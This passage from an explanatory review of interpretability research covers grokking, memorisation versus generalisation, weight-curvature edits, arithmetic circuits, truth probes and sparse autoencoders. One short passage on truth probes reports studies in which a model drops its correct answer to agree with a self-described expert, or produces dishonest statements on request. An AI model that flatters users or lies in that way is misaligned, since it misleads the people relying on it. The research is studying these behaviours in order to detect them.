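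Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalisation in OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts language model. Each of its layers contains many separate MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The researchers took ten evenly spaced checkpoints and counted a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stayed close to its final value. They then matched groups of these texts with similar benchmark questions on mathematics, programming, common sense and specialist knowledge.

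Accuracy on the matched questions tended to rise after the loss on the training texts had levelled off. The rise came at different times for different groups, and the delay was longer for texts that the model memorised later. Li and colleagues call this local grokking.

They also tracked which experts the model used for each text, layer by layer, and called this sequence the text's pathway. Pathway distance counts the changes needed to turn one text's pathway into another's. After memorisation, this distance generally fell, meaning the model processed different texts more similarly, but it rose in the last layer. Pathway consistency measures how smoothly the choice of experts changes from one layer to the next within a single text. Across the four subjects, the correlation with benchmark accuracy was between −0.93 and −0.98 for pathway distance and between 0.92 and 0.99 for pathway consistency.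 Training loss was related to accuracy much more weakly and less regularly.

Those high correlations rest on very few data points. Li and colleagues used only checkpoints from after accuracy had begun its steady rise. Several of their rank correlations are exactly 0.9487, the value for four points in perfect order with two of them tied, and the other values are consistent with five or six points. Almost anything that changes steadily during training will correlate strongly with accuracy over so few checkpoints. Pathway distance was also low at the start of training, when the model sent nearly all texts through the same experts, so a low value alone doesn't indicate generalisation.

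The word "memorised" is also questionable because, as Li and colleagues point out, the loss on a text can level off in this kind of training before the model has seen that text. The model must then be predicting the text from what it learned elsewhere, which is generalisation by the usual definition. They may have observed a delay between predicting text well and answering questions about the same subject, with no early stage of rote storage.

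Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, raise two other objections. Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so pretraining alone may not account for the changes in accuracy, and they defined grokking from the training loss without a separate validation set. As a substitute for separate training and validation sets, Muckatira and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". They counted a model as correct if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. They called a pair "exposed" if the key phrase from either sentence, here "this sketch" or "this sketches", occurred word for word in the training text.

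The researchers trained small models, with 35 to 130 million parameters, for 2,000 steps (updates of the weights). Across five grammatical patterns, the 60-million-parameter model reached 80% accuracy on exposed pairs 100 to 900 steps before it did on the others. To check whether the lag could be due to chance, the researchers randomly divided the same pairs 1,000 times, keeping the group sizes the same. These random divisions rarely produced lags as long.

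This is closer to a proper comparison of seen and unseen cases, but it doesn't show that the model stored the exposed phrases first. A phrase counted as exposed even if it first occurred near step 2,000, long after the model had learned the pattern. Phrases that occur in the text also tend to contain more common words, which a model may learn to handle sooner, and the random divisions don't control for that. Muckatira and colleagues also selected the five patterns from 67. They excluded many because the models learned them too early or never learned them well enough, and dropped one eligible pattern because it had no lag. The lag looks different from grokking in modular addition, where the network spent thousands of epochs with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy.

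### Whether verb classes come before verbs

Linguists have long debated whether children learn abstract categories early and use them to learn individual words, or first store phrases they have heard and generalise from these later. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) tested which order a language model follows, using 450 checkpoints of GPT-2 small, an early model from OpenAI.

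They compared verbs such as "give" and "sell", which can take a recipient after "to", with verbs of motion such as "go" and "walk", which take a destination. For each verb, they collected real sentences up to the words "to the" and averaged the probabilities the model gave to every possible next token. They then measured how different these averages were for every pair of verbs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence

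D(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)]

where P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and H, as before, is the average surprise. D is 0 if P and Q are identical and about 0.69 if they have nothing in common.

Jian and Manning found that the two classes of verbs separated about 50 training steps before verbs within a class, such as "give" and "sell", began to differ. If GPT-2 learned verbs one at a time, the verbs within a class should have moved apart first. In a second comparison, between verbs like "meet" and verbs like "spray", the two changes happened at the same time. Jian and Manning also built a simple learner that only counts the words occurring with each verb, and there the individual verbs diverged first. They concluded that GPT-2 has a bias towards learning abstractions first.

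Houghton and Kapatsinski dispute this inference. They simulated learners that estimate each verb's probabilities only from that verb's own data. These learners have no verb classes, so they can't be learning an abstraction first, but under many settings they appear to do so.

The reason lies in the two tests for when learning has begun. In the simulations, the classes count as separate when at least 10% of the verbs are significantly closer to their own class than to the other one. This test is relative: it ranks the distances, so their size doesn't matter. Verbs within a class count as different when their average divergence stays above 0.01 for three checks in a row, which is an absolute threshold. Suppose that early in training the distances are all close to 0.0010 within classes and 0.0012 between them. The relative test succeeds, but the average within a class is only a tenth of the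 absolute threshold. If all the distances then grow more than tenfold, the ranking stays the same and the second test succeeds too, so the classes seem to be learned first even though only the scale has changed.

Houghton and Kapatsinski's simplest learner works in just this way. Its estimate for a verb v is

estimate = (1 − α) × uniform + α × Pᵥ

where the uniform part gives every word the same probability, Pᵥ is the verb's true distribution, and α rises from near 0 to 1 as the learner improves. While α is small, every distance grows roughly with α², so the ranking hardly changes while the distances get larger. In 5,400 runs, the classes separated first in 85%, the individual verbs diverged first in 12%, and in the remaining 3% the simulation did not detect both changes. Most of the exceptions had only weak differences between the classes.

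A more realistic learner draws words one at a time and counts them. After n observations, it estimates the probability of word t as (count of t + k)/(n + kV), where V is the number of possible words (1,000 here) and a larger k makes each observation change the estimate less. Seeing a word once makes it 11 times as probable as any unseen word when k = 0.1, but only twice as probable when k = 1.

| k | Classes separate first | Individual verbs diverge first | Tie or not detected |
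|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 41% | 19% |
| 1 | 70% | 17% | 13% |

When k is small, the words that happen to come first make each verb look distinctive, so the verbs in a class diverge almost immediately. When k is large, these chance differences have little effect, and the words that a whole class shares become detectable first. Whether individual differences or shared patterns appear first therefore depends on how strongly a learner reacts to single observations. Jian and Manning's counting learner showed one order, but other memorising learners would not necessarily show the same one.

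The simulations show that a model can separate the classes first without learning abstractions first. As Houghton and Kapatsinski acknowledge, they don't show that GPT-2 memorises. The simulated verbs are artificial, so no value of k corresponds directly to GPT-2. But one assumption seems realistic, because Houghton and Kapatsinski found that at the first checkpoint of a small transformer, the predictions after all 71 verbs were nearly uniform and distances within and between classes were practically equal.

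The pair of verb classes that changed at the same time isn't conclusive evidence for either side. Each class had only 16 verbs, compared with 35 and 36 in the other comparison. With fewer verbs, a ranking test needs a clearer difference to reach significance, so it may simply have detected these classes later.

Houghton and Kapatsinski suggest that GPT-2 may behave like a learner with a large k because transformers combine what they learn about a single word with averages over similar words. They argue that this pooling is not evidence of abstraction, since it could follow from how a network spreads information over its weights. But their simulated learners lack this sharing between verbs. If the model uses one internal state for what "give" and "sell" have in common, that state would be a concept representation in the sense used here, even if it is not separate from what the model knows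 about each verb.

A test on unseen combinations would be more informative than the order of learning. Suppose a model has seen a new verb of giving in a few sentences, but never followed by "family" or "airport". The counting learner must give both words the same probability after that verb, because it has no data on either. A model that draws on other verbs of giving should prefer "family". Passing this test would rule out the learners that Houghton and Kapatsinski simulated, but not a standard exemplar model, which can compare the new verb with stored ones. Ruling that out too would require a case where relying on the most similar verbs would lead to the wrong answer, as relying on the neighbouring patterns did in Gray's experiment with rows of cells.

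## Separating recall from general mechanisms inside trained models

Nanda and colleagues could remove the addition algorithm from their network because they had already worked out what it was. Nobody can describe a large language model in that much detail, so researchers need a way to sort its weights without first understanding them. Merullo and colleagues sorted the weights of OLMo-2 7B by loss curvature, and the resulting edit damaged recitation far more than reasoning.

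### Sharp for one item, flat on average

Near the end of training, a small change of size ε to the weights raises the loss by roughly ½hε², where h is the curvature of the loss in the direction of the change. Researchers call a direction sharp if h is large and flat if h is small.

Earlier studies found that individual memorised examples tend to be sharp, meaning that a small change to certain weights can spoil the model's answer. If a model has stored a phone number, for example, a few weights may need almost exactly their current values. To get rid of memorised text, Merullo and colleagues removed the flattest directions rather than the sharpest, because they measured curvature as an average over many texts. Each memorised text is sharp in a different direction, so those directions look flat on average.

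Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has memorised 1,000 passages. Each has a curvature of 100 in its own direction and zero in the directions of the others. Averaged over all the passages, the curvature in each of these directions is only 0.1. If the model also uses one direction for the grammar of every passage, with a curvature of 5 for each, the average there is still 5, which is 50 times higher than in the memorised directions.

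Computing the curvature for every combination of weights in a large model is impractical, so they used an approximation called K-FAC:

1. They ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model. For each weight matrix they recorded the activations going in and the gradients coming back, which indicate how the loss would respond to a change in the matrix's output.
2. They found the main patterns vⱼ in the inputs, each with a strength μⱼ, and the main directions uᵢ in the gradients, each with a strength λᵢ.
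3. They rewrote the matrix as a sum of components, W = Σ Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ. Each component responds to one input pattern and writes in one output direction, and its average curvature is about λᵢμⱼ.
4. They kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest.

They applied this to two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25 of 32. The method can sort the weights without a list of memorised texts, but they used one to choose the layers.

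| Task | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting training text exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Reciting historical quotations exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Trivia with the source text supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| School-level word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Counting objects in a list | 62.4% | 39.6% |
| Evaluating true/false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |

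The quotations are a useful check because they were not used to choose the settings. A rival method, trained to suppress a chosen set of memorised texts, did nearly as well on the training text but left 60% of the quotations intact. The curvature edit therefore removed something that memorised texts have in common.

The edit did not remove all recitation. In a stress test that changes the position of the prompt, the edited model reproduced 13.3 tokens of a memorised text on average, up from 6.6. The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. A simpler method, which splits each matrix without using any data, suppressed recitation about as well in the 7B model, so curvature isn't the only way to find the weights involved in recitation.

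Accuracy on facts about common relations, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed, but accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78% of its original value. This fits the averaging argument, since a model should use the weights for a common fact more often. The damage to arithmetic could be very specific. In a problem about three cities with 20, 80 and 160 sheep, the edited model worked out all three numbers in the same words as the original model, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

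The improvement on true/false expressions is less impressive than it looks. In an example from Merullo and colleagues, the original model gets "False or not True and False" wrong and the edited model correctly answers "False". But the edited model is right by luck, because it groups the expression wrongly and evaluates "False or not True" as true.

The edit seems mainly to identify weights that the model rarely uses. Memorised passages depend on such weights, but so might a general procedure for a task that seldom comes up in the text sample. Repeating the analysis with a sample full of sums would help to tell these apart, because a shared procedure for addition should then have high average curvature, while separately stored sums should still have low average curvature. The location of the edit also matters, because it left the attention heads unchanged, and a model can use those to copy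 an answer from a supplied text.

### Two accounts of arithmetic

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that language models use neither a proper algorithm nor a store of complete sums for arithmetic. Working mainly with Llama3-8B, they used activation patching to find the parts of the model that matter for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Attention heads bring the numbers and the operator together at the end of the prompt, and MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of that layer's total, were enough for each operation.

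Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result has a particular remainder. For 226 − 68, neurons that favour results from 150 to 180 and results ending in 8 would together leave 158, 168 and 178, and a neuron for another range could pick out 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection of patterns a bag of heuristics. Their automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern, although an overlap of only 60% was enough to count as a match.

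To test whether the patterns matter, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. Switching off neurons from several types that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy much more. In Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics built up gradually, and the researchers found no sign that these had replaced an earlier method. But the model could already do arithmetic at the first checkpoint they studied, so they would have missed any earlier stage of rote learning.

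Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3.1-8B. They argue that these models do use an algorithm, a version of the rotations Nanda and colleagues found in modular addition. Their evidence comes from sums of two numbers between 0 and 99.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" describes the activations for a number a with nine quantities: a itself, plus cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. With only one value of T, these quantities trace a helix, like a spiral staircase. The height gives the size of the number and the angle gives its place in a cycle, so with T = 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 lie directly above one another.

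To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they ran it on a sum with one number changed, then replaced the activations for that number with the helix fit for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.21. Using the actual activations for the original number raised it by 8.34, and using a nine-term polynomial fit raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. Later in the model, they found a helix for the answer, a + b. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 seem to build this helix, and later MLPs convert it into a token.

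Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs combine the two helices using trigonometric identities, but they couldn't isolate that computation, which is the crucial step. The helix for the answer had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. For three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than a general-purpose summary of the activations with the same number of dimensions, so the models probably also represent numbers in other ways.

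The two accounts are closer than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could take its input from the circle with T = 10, and one that responds to a range of results could take its input from the line or the circle with T = 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that waves with these four periods describe the important neurons in GPT-J fairly well. When they replaced the neurons' real inputs with the fitted waves, the model kept about 75% of its performance.

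The disagreement is about how the model gets from a and b to a + b. "Algorithm" is a fair description if the same operation combines the helices for every pair of numbers, while "bag of heuristics" is better if different neurons cover different ranges and leave gaps. Nikankin and colleagues also found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, which is evidence against one mechanism for all arithmetic but little evidence about addition alone.

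### A table of digit sums with many uses

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced which features contributed to particular outputs of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. A review of the related paper *Circuit Tracing* describes three kinds of feature involved in 36 + 59 = 95. Some detect properties of the two numbers, some act like entries in a table, and some represent a property of the sum, such as being close to 92. The relevant table entry responds to a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. An answer close to 92 that ends in 5 is probably 95.

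According to a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the same entry is active when the model works out the year of a citation or fills in a value in a spreadsheet. For example, a model can date volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960 by adding 36 to 1959, although no plus sign appears in the text. These selected cases show that the model can reuse the entry, but not how often it does. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) also describes such traces as only partly revealing the steps a model took.

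Such a table has features of both memory and a general mechanism, so it is hard to classify as either. The model seems to have stored the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. But it detects when a task calls for addition and uses that fact in sums it may never have seen, whereas a memorised speech is useful in only one context.

The table also needs only 100 entries, far fewer than storing complete two-digit sums would take, and it works for whole numbers of any length. The model still needs another way to find the remaining digits. So by the definition used here, the whole process generalises even though one part is memorised.

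A model that has only memorised a base-10 table is limited to those facts, so it would fail in base 9, as GPT-4 often did in tests by Wu and colleagues. But a model that uses rotations around a circle with period T = 10 is also suited only to base 10, so failure in base 9 doesn't show which method a model uses.

### Wrong answers that leave the rule intact

A model might also keep a general mechanism while memorising answers that contradict it. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on 40,000 four-digit sums, 5% of which had wrong answers. Every digit in each wrong answer differed from the correct digit, so the transformers had to memorise these answers. They eventually reproduced nearly all of them and still solved nearly all new sums.

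The main model learned in the reverse order to grokking. By training step 4,000, it gave correct answers to almost all the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen those answers. It began to give the wrong answers from its training data only after step 5,000.

Even then, the model seemed to work out the correct answer first. Du and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to an earlier layer. At layer 2, this gave the correct first digit for about 50% of the mislabelled sums and the memorised one for about 10%. At layer 3, the figures were about 0% and 100%. These figures cover only the first digit, which a model can often get by adding the two leading digits. But when the researchers supplied the correct first digit, the model almost always completed the correct answer.

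They also examined how memorisation changed individual neurons. The model had memorised 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, which is actually 7564. One neuron normally responded to certain results, including those between 7,000 and 9,000. During memorisation, its activity for this sum fell from 2.07 to 0.18, while its general pattern stayed much the same. When the researchers restored the higher layers' MLP activity from before memorisation, the model mostly stopped giving the wrong answers but could still solve new sums.

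In a second task, the model had to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" A model that has memorised a wrong answer doesn't need to know who the mentor is to give it. Yet removing information about the mentor from the activations also made the memorised answers less likely. Du and colleagues conclude that memorisation builds on the general mechanism. Their control removed only one direction from the activations, while removing what a probe uses to distinguish 20 possible mentors can take out up to 20, so some of the effect may come from removing more information of any kind.

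If they are right, researchers could remove a memorised exception without harming the rule, but damaging the rule would also damage the exceptions. That would fit the results on OLMo-2, where recitation collapsed but many other abilities survived. The comparison is loose, though, because a memorised passage is not an exception to a rule in the way a wrong sum is.

### Recovering correct labels from corrupted training

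At 5% noise, the transformers still gave correct answers to new sums. When most of the labels are wrong, a network's answers to new inputs get much worse. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) asked whether such a network still contains the information it needs to do better. They trained image classifiers after replacing up to 100% of the labels with random ones. With ten classes, replacing 80% of the labels changes about 72% of them, because a random label is sometimes the right one.

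The probe groups the training images by their corrupted labels and, for each group, finds the main directions in the activations at one layer. It then assigns a new image to the group whose directions best fit the image's activations. At 80% corruption, one network classified only 34% of new handwritten digits correctly, but the probe classified over 80% correctly using the network's activations. For pictures of clothing, the network scored about 25% and the probe about 75%. In almost every case below 100% corruption, the probe was more accurate than the network in at least one layer.

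At 80% corruption, about 28% of the images labelled "3" really are threes, and each other digit makes up about 8%. Because the true threes are the largest group, a method based on what the images have in common can recover the right class. The network had the same labels, but its training rewarded fitting all of them, including the wrong ones.

The probe may also be using information that was already in the images. In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026), the probe scored well above chance even on untrained networks. In some early layers of an untrained ResNet-18, the most modern network in the study, the probe was more accurate than the network itself became at any point in training with highly corrupted labels. Training did improve the probe's accuracy in most of the other networks. It rose with the network's own accuracy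 early on, then fell less as the network memorised the wrong labels.

### What removal and decoding establish

A probe's success at decoding shows only that the information is present in the network. For example, in another test, Ketha and Ramaswamy gave their probe the true labels of the training images, and it scored 95% on new handwritten digits in a network trained on completely random labels. The network could not have learned from those random labels which images were threes, so the probe must have learned that from the true labels.

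Their follow-up study put the directions from a simpler probe into the network's final layer. In many cases, this immediately improved the network's answers, so the information was in a form that the final layer could use. ResNet-18 was again an exception, and at lower levels of corruption the edit made its answers worse. Even where the edit worked, it changed how the network read its activations, so it can't show that the original network used them that way.

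Removing part of a network tests whether the network uses it, but the results are easy to misread. A skill may survive because the network has a backup, as when Llama3-8B still solved most sums after losing one type of heuristic. If the skill disappears, the removed part was necessary for it, but that part could have stored an answer or performed one step in a general procedure.

The best evidence comes from cases where removing part of a network restores a correct answer. Merullo and colleagues trained an 86-million-parameter image classifier on photographs, 10% of which had random labels, then removed low-curvature components from its first and last layers. Before the edit, the classifier gave the memorised label for 81.6% of the mislabelled photographs and the true one for 10.5%. Afterwards, the figures were 3.5% and 66.5%, and accuracy on new photographs rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The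 edited classifier did almost as well on the mislabelled photographs as on new ones. The edit supplied no new labels, so the classifier must already have had a general way of recognising what the mislabelled photographs showed, which the memorised labels had been overriding.

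## Probes and features: finding a concept in a network's activations

The edit to OLMo-2 removed weights without targeting a particular concept. A researcher using a probe instead starts with a concept, such as truth, and tests whether a classifier can detect it from the model's activations.

### How a linear probe works

Most probes are linear, which means that they can only compute a weighted sum of the activations. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained theirs on true and false statements, using the formula

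p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

Here h is the list of activations at the end of a statement, μ is the average of these lists over the training statements, and w is the list of weights that the probe learns. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the sum into a probability.

As an invented example, suppose a layer has only two activations and the probe has learned w = (2, −1). After the average is subtracted, the activations for "The city of Paris is in France" are (1.5, 0.5). The weighted sum is 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.5, so the probability is 0.92. For "The city of Paris is in Japan", the activations are (−1, 0.5), which give a sum of −2.5 and a probability of 0.08. A real layer has thousands of activations (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B), so w is a direction in a space with that many dimensions.

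### Memorised words and random labels

Many early probes predicted parts of speech. "Dog" is nearly always a noun, so a probe can score well by recognising each word and memorising its usual label, even if the model has no general representation of nouns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can memorise labels in this way. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 part-of-speech labels and kept it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

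Researchers tested probes on ELMo, an older language model. MLP probes have an extra layer of hidden units, so they can learn more complicated patterns than linear probes.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes label parts of speech equally well, but the large MLP could have learned almost any set of labels, so its success is weak evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because individual words are easier to identify from the first layer.

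Control tasks have known flaws as a baseline for probes, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents them as one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one, so the score depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks remove ambiguity. For example, "record" can be a noun or a verb, but it always has the same label in the control task.

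### Clues in the text itself

A probe can also succeed because the input gives the answer away. To check for this, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on simple properties of the input, such as short sequences of letters, without using the model at all. He calls their score the floor. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows, and the useful quantity is how much of the gap between them the probe covers:

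(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Earlier researchers reported that Llama-2 represents the coordinates of places around the world. Garg found that the letters in the places' names alone predicted the coordinates with an R² of 0.61, but the published probes still closed 63–77% of the remaining gap. For places within New York City, the letters alone reached an R² of 0.33, and the probe on the largest model reached 0.36. The names often contain boroughs and street numbers, so this result isn't evidence that the model has an internal map of the city.

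In Othello, a classifier that uses only who placed each disc, and ignores all the flips, labels 80% of squares correctly. An early linear probe for black, white and empty squares labelled only 74% correctly. When researchers trained a linear probe to label discs as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, it reached 99%. That is good evidence that the network keeps track of flips, and it shows that a probe can fail because the researcher has defined the concept differently from how the network represents it.

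### Truth probes on new kinds of statement

A stronger test is to train a probe on one dataset and test it on another, because clues in the wording seldom carry over between datasets. Truth suits this test well, because a true statement about numbers and a true statement about Spanish vocabulary may have little in common besides being true.

Garg applied his floor to truth probes by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark. On statements about which of two numbers is larger, a classifier that used only the text scored 0.97–0.99, so a probe's success there means little. But when Garg trained the text classifier on number comparisons and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it scored 0.49, no better than guessing. The probes scored 0.97 on the same test, covering (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or 94%, of the gap between the text classifier's score and the ceiling of 1. Number comparisons and translations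 must therefore share something in the activations other than their wording.

Poulis and colleagues found that this kind of transfer has limits. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on new statements of that form. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", they scored close to 0 because they ranked false statements above true ones. A probe that detects whether a city and a country belong together would do the same. In the middle layers the problem disappeared. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) had suggested that success with negation depends more on the model than on the type of probe, and these results suggest that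 it also depends on the layer.

Probes had more trouble with statements that required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on these scored 0.82, so the activations held some information about whether they were true. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on the longer lists, presumably because two cities can be checked one at a time without counting. Yet at a later layer, a probe trained on single sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 scored 0.96 on average on simple facts about cities. The probes also failed on longer sums, but Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the model could solve them, and if it couldn't, there was no knowledge of the answer to detect.

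The wording of the prompt also affects the truth directions. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before the simple factual statements, the truth directions were almost at right angles to those found without the question. This is a failure of invariance, since the statements and their truth stayed the same.

### One concept of truth or several

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, tested whether probes could detect when a model's own answers were right. They used seven sets of questions and worked mainly with Qwen 2.5 7B. Probes transferred between three sets of general knowledge questions, but mostly failed to transfer between general knowledge, biology and mathematics. Training on six sets did not produce a probe that worked well on the seventh. Most pairs of probes also pointed in very different directions,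 with a cosine similarity below 0.5 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle).

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, got better transfer with Llama 3.3 70B. They used five types of statement, which were true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction or in an ethical sense, and a probe trained on any one type worked well on the others. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In the first, the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the second, the prompt asked for statements from a dishonest person, and the researchers counted true statements as lies because they broke the user's expectation. Because the labels are reversed in the second kind, a probe that tracked only truth should score close to 0 on it and a probe that tracked honesty in the researchers'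 sense should score close to 1, so 0.55 matches neither.

Ying and colleagues then trained a probe on all the domains together, and it did well on every one. They conclude that the model has general truth directions as well as narrow ones, and that a probe trained on one domain can miss the general ones. However, a direction that works in every domain need not reflect a single concept. Suppose true and false factual statements differ only along a horizontal axis, while honest and flattering answers differ only along a vertical one. A diagonal direction separates both pairs, even though the model represents the two differences independently. Azizian and colleagues found that adding up separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on all their tasks, as we would expect if the single probe were combining separate directions. Transfer to a domain that the probe never trained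 on is better evidence of a shared concept, and Ying and colleagues did find such transfer for the five types of truth.

The low cosine similarities are weaker evidence for separate concepts than the failures of transfer are. Activations vary mainly along a few dimensions, fewer than 100 of 8,192 in Ying and colleagues' data, so two probes can differ greatly along the other dimensions and still give the same answers. When the researchers weighted each dimension by how much the activations varied along it, the similarity between two probes predicted almost perfectly how well one would transfer to the other's data (R² = 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity).

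When a probe doesn't transfer, the problem may be the probe or the model's representation. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tried to separate these by training new probes on altered statements. They added typing errors, put the words in an unusual order or translated the statements into French and Spanish. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96 on the original simple statements, but their scores fell as the model assigned the text lower probability. The same happened on benchmark questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. Haller and colleagues conclude that the model's knowledge is tied to familiar wording.

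That conclusion is stronger for clean rewordings than for misspelt text, since a model that can't parse a garbled sentence can't classify it as true or false. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that changing the register, such as from formal to informal, left the truth direction for medical questions largely intact, although negation and a change of text collection still caused failures. So the probes detect something more general than the wording of particular statements, but it doesn't cover everything people would call true or honest.

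### When a concept is decodable before the model uses it

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) compared what probes could decode with what models did at 19 checkpoints during training. One probe read the activations of Pythia-410M just before a verb and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural. This is difficult in a sentence like "The keys to the cabinet are here", where the nearest noun is singular and the subject is plural. The probe reached about 93% accuracy, though a classifier that used only the last word before the verb reached 84.7%.

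The probe improved fastest at around training step 300, while the model's preference for grammatical sentences improved fastest at around step 1,400. A probe could also still decode the overall frequencies of words after the models' predictions had come to resemble those frequencies and then moved away from them. A probe's score is therefore a poor guide to when a model starts or stops relying on a concept.

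Wang and colleagues also asked when training puts pressure on a concept. They took the directions that a probe uses and measured what share of the loss gradient, the response of the loss to small changes in the activations, lies in them. They compared this share with what random directions would capture, and subtracted the result for a probe with random labels:

Concept Energy = log₂(real share / chance share) − log₂(control share / chance share)

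If random directions would capture 1% of the gradient, the real probe's directions capture 4% and the control's capture 2%, then the Concept Energy is 2 − 1 = 1. Concept Energy first peaked before the steepest rise in the probe's selectivity for 11 of 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and 9 of 12 in Pythia-1B. But when the researchers instead dated the pressure by the point at which half of the total Concept Energy had built up, it preceded the steepest rise for only 4 of 12 concepts in each model. They also warn that Concept Energy is not evidence that a model uses a concept.

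### Searching for features without labels

A probe can only find a concept that somebody has thought of and labelled. Sparse autoencoders, like the one that picked out the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, look for features without labels. An autoencoder takes a model's activations x, converts them into a much longer list of feature values f, and tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

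x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and x̂ is the rebuilt version of x. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. In a standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature values)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the use of many features at once, so the autoencoder has to describe each input with only a few of its many features. Researchers then name each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

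Sparse autoencoders are based on the idea, called superposition, that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in its activations. If so, a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, but a sparse autoencoder can in principle recover the separate directions.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet and found millions of features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish this feature's sensitivity (it responded to the bridge across wordings, languages and images) from its specificity (only this bridge produced its strongest activations). According to Anthropic, the languages included English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek. The feature could still respond weakly to similar bridges or other San Francisco landmarks.

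*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that names based on the strongest examples are misleading, because most of the text that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge. This is consistent with the specificity test, which covered only the strongest activations, but it means the name describes only part of what the feature responds to. Whether this matters depends on what the rest of the model does with the weak activations.

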